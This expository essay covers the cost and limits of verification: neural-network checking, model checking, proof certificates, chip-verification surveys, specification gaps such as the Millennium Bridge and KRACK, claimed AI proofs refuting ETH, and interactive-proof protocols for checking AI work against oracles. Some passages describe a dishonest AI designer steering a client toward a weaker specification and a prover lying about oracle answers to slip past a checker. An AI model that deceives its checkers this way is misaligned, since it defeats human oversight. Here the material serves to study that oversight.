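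Even so, the checks were slow. One requirement concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The algorithm proved it for 41 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. Finding an input that broke another requirement took 11 hours, though anyone could then confirm the violation by running the network once. The software also used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not guaranteed to be sound, although the team tried to keep the rounding accurate.

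The work needed for the check depended heavily on how many conditions the claim covered. In one experiment, the team chose a single input and asked whether changing each measurement by up to δ could alter the advice. For the input in the table below, the answer was always no.

| Largest change, δ | Time to prove that the advice stays the same |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
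| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds (about 4 hours) |

Making δ ten times larger multiplied the time by roughly 2,400. Because there are five measurements, the region of possible inputs grew by a factor of 100,000, so the algorithm scaled much better than testing points on a grid would have. But checking δ = 0.1 around one input still covers far from all the possible encounters in the sky.

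The hardness results also apply to smaller networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) corrects problems with an earlier claim that finding an input with a given kind of output is NP-complete, and shows that this search is hard even for networks with one layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that confirming a limit on the output is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output number. More realistic models can be even harder to check. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), the check is PSPACE-hard for networks that use the low-precision numbers of real hardware, when the requirements concern individual bits. The check is undecidable for some networks that process graphs.

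Verification software has improved since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Some of the questions about the largest network were easy, such as whether changing one pixel of an image could change the answer. The contest also included two vision transformers, a more complicated kind of network. Their proposers had cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because larger ones are hard to check. These small transformers classified only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

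The contest's scoring reflects the asymmetry of evidence in coNP. Generally, nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a failing input, which the organizers can test by running the network. If it can't, the organizers accept the other program's answer that the requirement holds. A program gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but if every program wrongly reports that a requirement holds, the error goes undetected.

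### Controllers that never stop

The interlock on the lifting bridge has to respond to trains and ships for as long as the bridge is in use. Engineers can state its requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two examples are "always, if the span is up, the signal is red" and "always, if a ship is waiting, the span eventually rises". Each condition under which the interlock must meet these requirements is an endless sequence of arrivals and faults.

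Checking a finished controller against such a formula is called model checking. The software negates the formula and builds a small machine that recognizes every sequence of events in which the requirement fails. It then runs this machine alongside the controller and looks for a loop that both can repeat forever. Such a loop is a failure, such as a ship that waits while trains keep crossing. If there is no such loop, the requirement holds in every sequence the controller can produce.

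For a formula of length n, the machine can have about 2ⁿ states. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Producing the controller, called synthesis, is harder. The software must find a rule for responding correctly to each event before later events are known. The problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. For n = 10, ignoring constant factors, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

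Checking a reactive controller is provably easier than producing one. Exponential time is enough to solve every problem in PSPACE, but theorists have proved that it isn't enough for some problems that doubly exponential time can solve. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture.

Checking such a design still takes a lot of computation. For some formulas, the smallest correct controller has a doubly exponential number of states, so listing them would take about as long as finding the controller. Even a small controller can have too many states to visit. A circuit with 100 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need 40 trillion years to visit them all. By Shamir's theorem, a prover could convince a weak checker of the answer, but a prover using his protocol directly would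 have to do an infeasible amount of computation.

The real span also has an angle and a speed, which change continuously between one switching of the motors and the next. Systems that mix continuous motion with switching are called hybrid systems. Whether a hybrid system can ever reach a dangerous state is undecidable in general, because such a system can simulate any computer program. One continuous quantity can store a whole number k as 1/2ᵏ, so halving the quantity adds 1 to k and doubling it subtracts 1. Two such counters are enough to run any program. If the system enters the dangerous state exactly when the program halts, a method that always predicted whether the system reaches that state would solve the halting problem.

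This result rules out any single method that can check every hybrid system. It does not make any particular bridge impossible to check, because no real gauge could distinguish 1/2¹⁰⁰ from 1/2¹⁰¹. If the only continuous quantities are clocks that run at the same speed, a general method exists, although the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

### Witnesses for a claim about every condition

A client can ask the prover for help with all of these checks. A condition under which a design fails is a witness against it, but engineers and mathematicians have also found several kinds of witness in a design's favor.

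| Witness | Claim | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive invariant | The system never enters a bad state | It is true at the start, every step keeps it true, and it is false in every bad state |
| Lyapunov function | The system settles to rest | It is positive everywhere except at rest and falls along every motion |
| Barrier certificate | A continuous system never enters an unsafe region | It is at most zero at the start, positive in the unsafe region, and can't rise through zero |
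| Unsatisfiability proof | No combination of inputs causes a failure | Every line follows the rules of proof, and the last line is a contradiction |

An inductive invariant can cover a vast number of states in a few lines. Suppose 100 flip-flops form a ring, and each passes its value to the next at every clock tick. Flip-flops 1 and 51 each turn a signal green, and the two signals must never be green together. The circuit may start in any state in which no two opposite flip-flops are both on. There are 3⁵⁰ such states, about 7 × 10²³, so checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 20 million years.

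The requirement alone doesn't work as an invariant, because if flip-flops 50 and 100 are both on, it can hold now but fail after the next tick. We can instead use the stronger statement "no two opposite flip-flops are both on". Each tick gives every opposite pair the values that another opposite pair held before, so if the statement was true, it stays true. It also implies the requirement, because flip-flops 1 and 51 are opposite each other.

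The prover finds the stronger statement, so the checker only has to consider one step at a time instead of endless sequences of steps. In a more complicated circuit, though, the claim that every step keeps the statement true covers a huge number of states, so checking it is another coNP problem. A safe circuit may also have no short invariant. If every safe circuit had one, all of PSPACE would be contained in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which theorists do not expect.

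A Lyapunov function falls as a system settles, like the energy of a machine with friction. For the two motors, one candidate is V = x² + y², which changes at the rate −2x² − 2y² + 2(a + b)xy. Because 2xy is never more than x² + y², this rate is at most −(2 − a − b)(x² + y²). If a and b both lie between 0.5 and 0.9, V falls at a rate of at least 0.2(x² + y²) as both errors shrink toward zero. This short proof covers every pair of strengths in that range, even if the strengths drift while the span is moving.

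The same function can serve as a barrier certificate. If the combined error √(x² + y²) starts below 1 and becomes dangerous above 2, the function x² + y² − 2 is negative at the start, positive in the dangerous region, and always falling.

A design can be stable even when a proposed witness fails. With a = 3 and b = 0.1, the motors are stable because the product is 0.3, but x² + y² rises when the two errors are equal. x² + 10y² would work as a witness, so a client who insisted on x² + y² would reject a good machine.

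Finding a suitable function for a complicated machine is hard, so researchers now train neural networks to represent such functions. Kaulen and colleagues describe a contest problem that pairs a controller for a simplified drone with a learned Lyapunov function. The checker must confirm that the function meets the Lyapunov conditions throughout a region, which is again a claim about every input to a network. The networks in this problem have only 275 parameters.

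No format for such witnesses can cover every safe hybrid system. If one could, a computer could search for a dangerous run and for a witness of safety at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed and settle whether the system is safe, but that question is undecidable.

Unsatisfiability proofs are more general, because any true claim that a circuit or a formula never fails has one, but they can be extremely long. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They found a split for n = 7,824, which a computer can check in a second. Their proof that no such split exists for n = 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes.

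In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 fall into one group, and 625 and 7,800 fall into the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², 7,825 can't go in either group. To prove that every valid division has this pattern, the team split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 hours of processor time.

Checking the proof took about 16,000 hours. Because 200 terabytes is impractical to download, the team published a 68-gigabyte summary from which others can rebuild the proof. Rebuilding takes another 13,000 hours, so an outsider needs 29,000 hours to confirm a result that took 35,000 to find. A PCP would reduce the reading to a few thousand bits, but somebody would first have to encode the full 200-terabyte proof.

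Checking a proof can even take longer than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes repeating the work with a checking program that had been proved correct. Solving the million cases took 508 processor-days, converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The result still depends on a correct translation of the original question into a formula. For that step, Heule and colleagues used a 19-line program, short enough for a person to read.

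*Schur Number Five* (2017) later settled a similar question about sums with a proof of more than two petabytes, ten times as long as the earlier one. Checking it took about 36 processor-years, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). Nobody knows whether much shorter proofs exist. These puzzles are also exceptionally hard, and Heule and colleagues note that the same kind of solver is an important tool for checking hardware.

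### What chip makers spend on checking

Chips should suit these methods better than bridges do, because their behavior is digital and engineers can simulate it exactly. The best-known figures on how much effort it takes to check them come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design and verification software, commissions every two years from the Wilson Research Group. Siemens wrote the questions and analyzed the answers for the 2024 edition, according to the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* from Verification Academy, a Siemens training site, and the company benefits if verification looks difficult. The site's *Industry Data and Surveys* page nevertheless calls the survey vendor-independent.

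The latest edition, Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, appeared in September 2026. Of its 604 participants, 320 work on chips with a fixed design and 284 on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Participants said that verification took an average of 49 percent of project time for fixed-design chips and 51 percent for FPGAs.

A fixed chip achieves first-silicon success if the first version from the factory is good enough for production. Only 5 percent of participants reported this in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Among those working on FPGAs, 98 percent said at least one serious bug had escaped into production.

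Harry Foster of Siemens told Semiconductor Engineering for *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the success rate had historically been around 30 percent and had dropped to 24 percent before the 2024 survey. But the method of recruiting participants changed in 2024, so Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution in comparing earlier results with later ones. It also says that a sample provider recruited the 2024 participants, whereas the 2024 report describes a random sample from industry lists. The fall from 14.4 to 5 percent is a fairer comparison, though the 2026 survey included an especially large number of people from processor and AI-accelerator projects, which may be harder than average. Foster warns in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that the survey doesn't establish what caused the fall.

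Even in an industry with mature tools, verification takes up half of a project, and many faults still get through. That share doesn't mean that checking a chip is as hard as designing it, because it reflects how much checking companies choose to do. No company can visit every state of a processor, which has far more than 100 flip-flops. AI may reduce the work. In the same survey, 82.8 percent of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trial projects, mostly to find the causes of bugs and to write tests, although Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that only 9 percent called it broadly integrated.

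More computing power would not catch every fault. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and every formal check passes, yet the product fails when hardware, software and power supply interact in real use. Sometimes the chip violated a requirement that nobody had stated until engineers switched it on.

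## Who fixes the specification, and what if it is wrong?

Each formal model assumes the specification is fixed before the prover begins, so a check within the model can't detect a requirement that nobody has stated. In engineering, people write the specification, leave things out and change it as the design develops.

Suppose the truss designer reports that no design within the weight limit can keep the sag to 40 mm, and asks for a limit of 45 mm. The client must decide whether trains can run safely over a bridge that sags by 45 mm, and checking the design can't settle that. A dishonest designer could also steer the negotiation toward a weaker requirement that its design already meets, and the checker would then correctly confirm that the design meets it.

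A more capable designer can make an omission in the specification more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 truss designs meet a specification that omits wind, and 990 of them would survive the wind because they include diagonal bracing. A client who picked one at random would have a 1 percent chance of getting a truss that would fail in the wind. But bracing adds weight, so even an honest designer who searches thoroughly for the lightest compliant truss will probably submit one of the other ten.

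### The argument over proving programs correct

Computer scientists have argued about such gaps since the 1970s, when some hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a real program, because it would be long and dull.

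Complexity theorists still rely on this social process. *Retraction Note* (2026) withdrew a paper's results after an anonymous referee found a gap in a lemma that they all depended on. Sometimes the correction comes only after publication. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) objected that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP, published in a computer science journal, made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

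Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an early version of De Millo and colleagues' paper as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. He wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, so that the proof stayed manageable. Proof-checking software has since weakened the objection that such proofs are too dull for people to read, because a computer can check a million lines of them.

De Millo and colleagues' other argument has held up better. Somebody has to translate people's informal wishes into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that the translation is right. They also warned that people who believe a structure is provably correct tend to remove its safety margins, which makes any failure much worse.

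*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, traces the problem to the model of the world behind the specification. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof could have shown that the software treated radar echoes exactly as specified, but the people who modeled the world for it had not thought of the moon. Smith called the word "correct" misleading because such proofs establish that two descriptions agree with each other.

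James Fetzer (1988) raised a further objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof can settle how a program behaves on an abstract machine, whose rules are true by definition, but how the program behaves on a physical computer is an empirical question, since wires break and chips have faults.

In a joint letter, ten computer scientists condemned the article and the journal's decision to print it. John Dobson and Brian Randell gave a milder reply in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), arguing that specialists already understood these limits but the public did not. Avra Cohn, who had verified part of the design of a British military microprocessor called Viper, agreed with much of the criticism. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she wrote that a proof relates two descriptions of a device and can't cover either the physical chip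 or its designers' intentions. A company that had bought rights to Viper later sued the Ministry of Defence over its claims about the proof, but went into liquidation before a court heard the case.

The two sides disagreed more about the value of such proofs than about the logic. A proof that covers only a model may still remove most of the errors that matter, and researchers can measure how many remain.

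### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. The systems keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers found the bugs by reading code and running tests, and some of the bugs crashed servers or produced wrong results.

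| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system or network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The team found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. One specification did not express the guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. The 11 bugs in connecting code are also specification errors in a broad sense, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about files and networks. The team then built tests aimed at the boundaries of the verified code, and they detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

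The strongest evidence in favor of proofs comes from CompCert, a verified compiler. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs and compare the results from different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers. They found a few early errors in CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these, the researchers tested CompCert for six years of processor time and found no program that it translated wrongly.

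One CompCert problem did involve the specification. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor has only 16 bits for that number, so it must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. The formal description of the processor left out this limit. Another program, the assembler, rejected the instruction, so no harm followed.

Wi-Fi security had a less fortunate gap. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is. Vanhoef and Piessens broke the encryption anyway, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), with an attack known as KRACK:

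1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The phone installs the same key again and resets its packet counter to the starting value.

Wi-Fi encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits computed from the key and the counter. The result has a 0 where the two bits match and a 1 where they differ. If the string is 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. After the reset, the phone uses 0110 again, and the message 0010 becomes 0100. An attacker who combines the two encrypted messages gets 1001, the same result as combining the two original messages. Anyone who can guess the first message can then work out the second.

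The attack violates neither proven property, since the key stays secret and both parties are who they claim to be. The formal model had no rule for when a device should install the key, and none requiring it to do so only once.

Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) traced the causes of 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo probes. The errors that could endanger a spacecraft came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft actually needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Ordinary coding mistakes were rare, but the sample understates how common they were because it covers only late testing, after programmers had removed many of them.

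### A footbridge that met its code

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 2,000 people stood on it at once, and the deck swayed sideways by as much as 70 mm. The bridge closed two days later and reopened in February 2002, after engineers had fitted dampers to absorb the motion.

The engineers had correctly calculated the forces that the design code described. British engineers routinely checked how footsteps shake a bridge up and down, but the code did not cover the sideways forces that moved this one. Walkers also push slightly from side to side. When the deck begins to sway, they adjust their steps to keep their balance, which can push the deck further in the direction it is already moving.

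In *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001), Dallard and colleagues at Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, measured this effect. They found that each walker's sideways push was roughly k times the deck's sideways speed, with k about 300 newtons for every meter per second. Such a push feeds energy into the sway, while friction in the structure, called damping, removes it. The sway grows when the crowd puts in more than the damping takes out, which happens above

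N = 8πcfM/k

walkers. Here f is the number of sways per second, M is the mass that effectively moves, and c is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop the deck from oscillating at all. The formula assumes that people are spread evenly along the span.

For an illustrative span with M = 200,000 kg, f = 1 and c = 0.007, N is about 117. The span would show almost no movement in a test with 100 people, but with 130 its sway would keep growing. Arup saw a similar jump in sway on the bridge's north span when about 160 people were walking. The remedy is to add damping, since by the same formula twenty times as much damping allows twenty times as many walkers.

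Some of this was known before the bridge was built. In 1993, Japanese engineers published a study of a footbridge that swayed sideways under crowds, but the finding had not reached the code. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh and colleagues, 2021) argues that the sway can start without people falling into step, contrary to the popular explanation.

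The bridge would have swayed even if a prover had supplied a flawless proof that the original design met the code. The conditions in the previous section, such as arrangements of wagons, all came from a list that somebody had written. For this bridge, the list left out a crowd that reacts to the bridge, so a more thorough search of the listed loads would not have found it.

### A statement that mathematicians can read

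The assumption of a fixed statement suits mathematics much better. OpenAI presented its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as establishing statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The prize's organizers had chosen those statements, so OpenAI, as the prover, could not adjust them to fit its result.

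Somebody must still translate such a statement into Lean, but the translation can be short. OpenAI released ten other results with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking the translations requires reading twelve formal statements, compared with 249 pages of mathematics.

The clearest recent test is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition is an "or" of three variables or their negations, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest lists.

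On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved it. OpenAI told reporters that its model had found the proof on 16 October and that Lean had confirmed it a day later, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* relates. The claimed algorithm goes beyond finding a solution, because it counts all of them. According to Computational Complexity, its running time is a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by 2 to a power of order

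n · (log log n) / √(log n).

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lean checked a slightly weaker result, with (log log n)² in place of log log n in the formal statement. Either version would refute ETH, because the factor multiplying n eventually falls below any positive constant c.

It shrinks extremely slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unstated constants to 1. Trying every combination of values corresponds to a factor of 1.

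| Number of variables | Factor in the paper | Factor in the Lean statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 | 4 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 | 1 |

With these constants, the bound that Lean checked beats exhaustive search only when the number of variables has almost 20,000 digits, so the result makes no practical difference to sizing a truss.

It also does not settle whether P equals NP. A polynomial-time algorithm takes about 2 to the power k · log n steps for some constant k, and log n is tiny compared with the exponents above. ETH would be false if P equaled NP, but it could also be false if they differ.

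Since Lean had checked the steps, the reviewers mostly had to check what the formal statement meant. As Popular AI explains, they have to establish that it describes ordinary 3-SAT, that its definitions of a machine and of running time are the usual ones, and that other people can reproduce the check without questionable assumptions. The definition of a machine matters because a machine that could multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a proof about such a machine would have no bearing on ETH. OpenAI's formal version uses a machine that writes on a tape, which should exclude such single-step arithmetic, but somebody still has to read the definition to confirm this.

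Lean also accepts any statement that an author labels an axiom. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, a public package, claims a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP but rests on two added axioms. Its author describes them as established results, but Lean does not check that. Running several independent checking programs guards against bugs in any one of them, but all of them would accept the same axioms. Anthropic's November proof of the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP passed three such programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

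Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH, are organizing an independent review. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned that their participation is not certification. In an AFP interview published in The Standard, Paturi said that a company's announcement cannot replace the community's own assessment. In early December, Eurasia Review still described both results as claims.

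Theorists have meanwhile been rewriting the proof, a process that De Millo and colleagues thought gave proofs their authority. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler versions within days. John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages, developed with extensive help from ChatGPT. These proofs support OpenAI's translation of ETH into Lean as well as the logic of its proof, because people who start from the ordinary definition of ETH are unlikely to repeat an error in the Lean statement. When Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that ETH was "toast", he had not verified the proof himself.

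Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems are hard. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. A theorem that begins "if ETH is true" stays valid when ETH is false, but it no longer shows that anything is hard.

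### Specifications written by AI

Since people forget requirements, AI systems might help by writing specifications for them. Researchers have mostly tested this on small programs. *SpecGen* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write specifications for existing programs, and verification software confirmed that the program met its specification in 279 of 385 cases. These specifications help programmers document code, but they can reproduce the code's mistakes. If a program leaves out wind, its specification may too, and the program will still meet it.

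It is harder to write the specification from a description of what people want. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this with *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming problems in Lean. They counted a specification as sound if it accepts only correct results and complete if it accepts all of them. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a truss's members by weight, but the specification requires only that the output be a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require that every member appear in the output exactly once.

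In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the problems and a sound and complete specification for 51.0 percent, but proved its code correct for only 3.6 percent. *CLEVER* (Thakur and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test. A model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove that the program met the specification. The models completed the whole task for at most one of 161 problems.

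These models are now well over a year old, and the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far AI systems have come at proving things in Lean. Progress at writing specifications may be slower. Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Lean can check a proof automatically, but it can't check whether a specification expresses what somebody wanted. Both benchmarks scored models against reference specifications that people had written, but a new bridge has no such reference. A reference can also be wrong, as audits of some coding benchmarks have found.

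A client can still test a specification before relying on it. The client can have engineers damage a good design on purpose and check whether the specification rejects it. If they remove the wind bracing from a truss and the design still passes, the specification has a gap. The client can also commission two specifications from teams that don't communicate, and have software search for designs that meet one but not the other. Deciding whether one such design is acceptable, such as a bridge without handrails, is much easier than deciding whether 500 pages of requirements are complete.

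An AI system could do this searching on a large scale, and people would judge only the designs it finds. Confirming a gap is then like confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out. The claim that no gaps remain is also about every possible case, but here there is no written procedure R to test each one, because R would have to be the complete specification that the client lacks.

The searches also depend on what people notice when they see a design. Two teams working from the British code in the 1990s would probably both have left out the sideways sway, so comparing their specifications would not have revealed the omission. The drawings would not have looked wrong to an engineer either, because the fault appeared only when enough people walked across the bridge and responded to its movement.

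## Do the proofs still work when the check needs simulators, tests or human judgement?

Engineers found the sway of the Millennium Bridge only when people walked on it. Many other checks depend on answers from outside the calculation, whether from a test rig, an inspector, or a simulator whose code the client can't read. Complexity theorists model such a source as an oracle, a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. A proof may use the oracle's answers but nothing about how it produces them.

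A check of this kind is an ordinary program that, at some steps, needs an answer from a simulator, a test or a person. For a steel bridge, the program might get an inspector's answer about each weld, combine the answers with the calculated stresses, and output "accept" or "reject". The inspector's time is expensive, so the client wants to confirm the output using far fewer answers than the program needs.

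If the client has a simulator's source code, a run of the simulator is a written-out computation, and the proofs in the earlier sections apply. If a supplier runs the simulator on its own servers and returns only results, the simulator is an oracle for the client, and those proofs no longer work.

### Why the algebra fails

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. At the end of sum-check, the checker evaluated the interlock's polynomial with the relay in state 10, which was easy because the checker had the formula.

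Suppose the checker has only a rig that tests two parts, a and b, each either working (0) or broken (1). Write O(a, b) for the result. Exactly one polynomial with no power of a or b above the first agrees with the rig on all four tests:

(1 − a)(1 − b)·O(0, 0) + (1 − a)b·O(0, 1) + a(1 − b)·O(1, 0) + ab·O(1, 1)

At a = 10 and b = 5 its value is 36·O(0, 0) − 45·O(0, 1) − 40·O(1, 0) + 50·O(1, 1). The checker needs all four results to calculate this number. With 100 parts, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ tests. It could ask the prover for the number instead, but that would give the prover another chance to lie.

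Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE does hold if everyone can also consult this extended version of the oracle. A 1994 result showed that without the extended version, the theorem fails for almost every oracle chosen at random.

Debate does relativize, since a test rig could settle the interlock dispute. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as claiming that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that people will do the checking, and we can ask a person questions but can't write the person down as a formula. Guan and colleagues give a different reason, that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

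The rule that proofs must relativize is stricter than a bridge client needs. Much of a design check is calculation with every step written out, and a proof that doesn't relativize can certify that part. The rule matters for the parts that depend on welds, test specimens or the engineer's opinion.

### If every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no method with a single prover can reduce the number of questions the checker must ask for every oracle. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. For any time limit t, there is a t-step computation that no checker can verify with far fewer than t questions. This is true even if the checker and prover exchange many messages, even if the checker may run for longer than the computation,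 and even if the prover's resources are limited.

Suppose a program asks for the results of 1,000 tests and outputs whether the number of failures is even. Changing any one result changes the output. A dishonest prover can lie about the result of one test and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would if that result were true. The checker can detect the lie only by asking about that test. If it asks about 200 tests, it has a 20 percent chance of including that one.

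In a debate, an opponent who knows the results would name the false one, and the referee would ask a single question. But that requires a truthful opponent, an assumption Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that suit particular kinds of oracle or computation. Unlike random answers, people's answers to similar questions tend to be similar. Many computations also give the same output when a few of the oracle's answers are wrong.

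### Commit, prove, sample

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes which questions the program asks later, each later answer counts as right or wrong for the question the program actually asked.

Suppose cameras have taken 50,000 photographs of a bridge's steelwork, and the owner repaints the bridge if an inspector would see rust in more than 10 percent of them. The oracle is the inspector's judgment of a photograph. If the inspector would see rust in 4 percent of the photographs, wrong answers on up to 6 percent of them cannot change the decision not to repaint. If the inspector would see rust in 9.9 percent, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if at most 0.1 percent of the answers are wrong.

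For robust computations, one of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root hash of the list.
2. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that it has a list with this root, and that the program asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers.
3. The checker picks some entries at random, and the prover reveals them with the hashes that connect them to the root.
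4. The checker puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

The root commits the prover to its list. Without step 2, the prover could list 50,000 true answers that don't support its claim.

If the claim is false, the listed answers still lead the program to accept, so by robustness more than a fraction ε of them must be wrong. Each sample therefore has a chance above ε of finding a wrong answer. The protocol takes 2/ε samples, and the probability that they all miss is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 1/e², or about 13.5 percent. When ε is 1 percent, the checker takes 200 samples and misses with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13.4 percent. About 1,375 samples reduce that probability to one in a million. None of these numbers depends on how many questions the program asks.

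Chen and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on a hash, and a version for a special kind of oracle. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Version | Questions the checker asks | Sound against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | Any prover |
| Robust, with d rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers | d/ε | Any prover |
| Robust, with a hash | 1/ε | Provers that can't break the hash |
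| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | Provers that can't break the cryptography |

Without a hash, the checker has to do more work, which grows with the computation's depth and the number of wrong answers it tolerates. With a million questions and a tolerance of 1 percent, the computation tolerates 10,000 wrong answers.

A low-degree oracle gives answers that all lie on a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of this kind differ almost everywhere, so one query at a random point is enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. But the checker must be able to query points outside the real data, such as relay state 10. A database of steel properties could be extended to such points because all its entries are available, but a test rig couldn't be.

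### Knowing how much error is tolerable

The protocol needs a value for ε, and working it out can be as hard as running the computation. In the paint example, the tolerance depends on how many photographs show rust, which is what the owner wants to find out.

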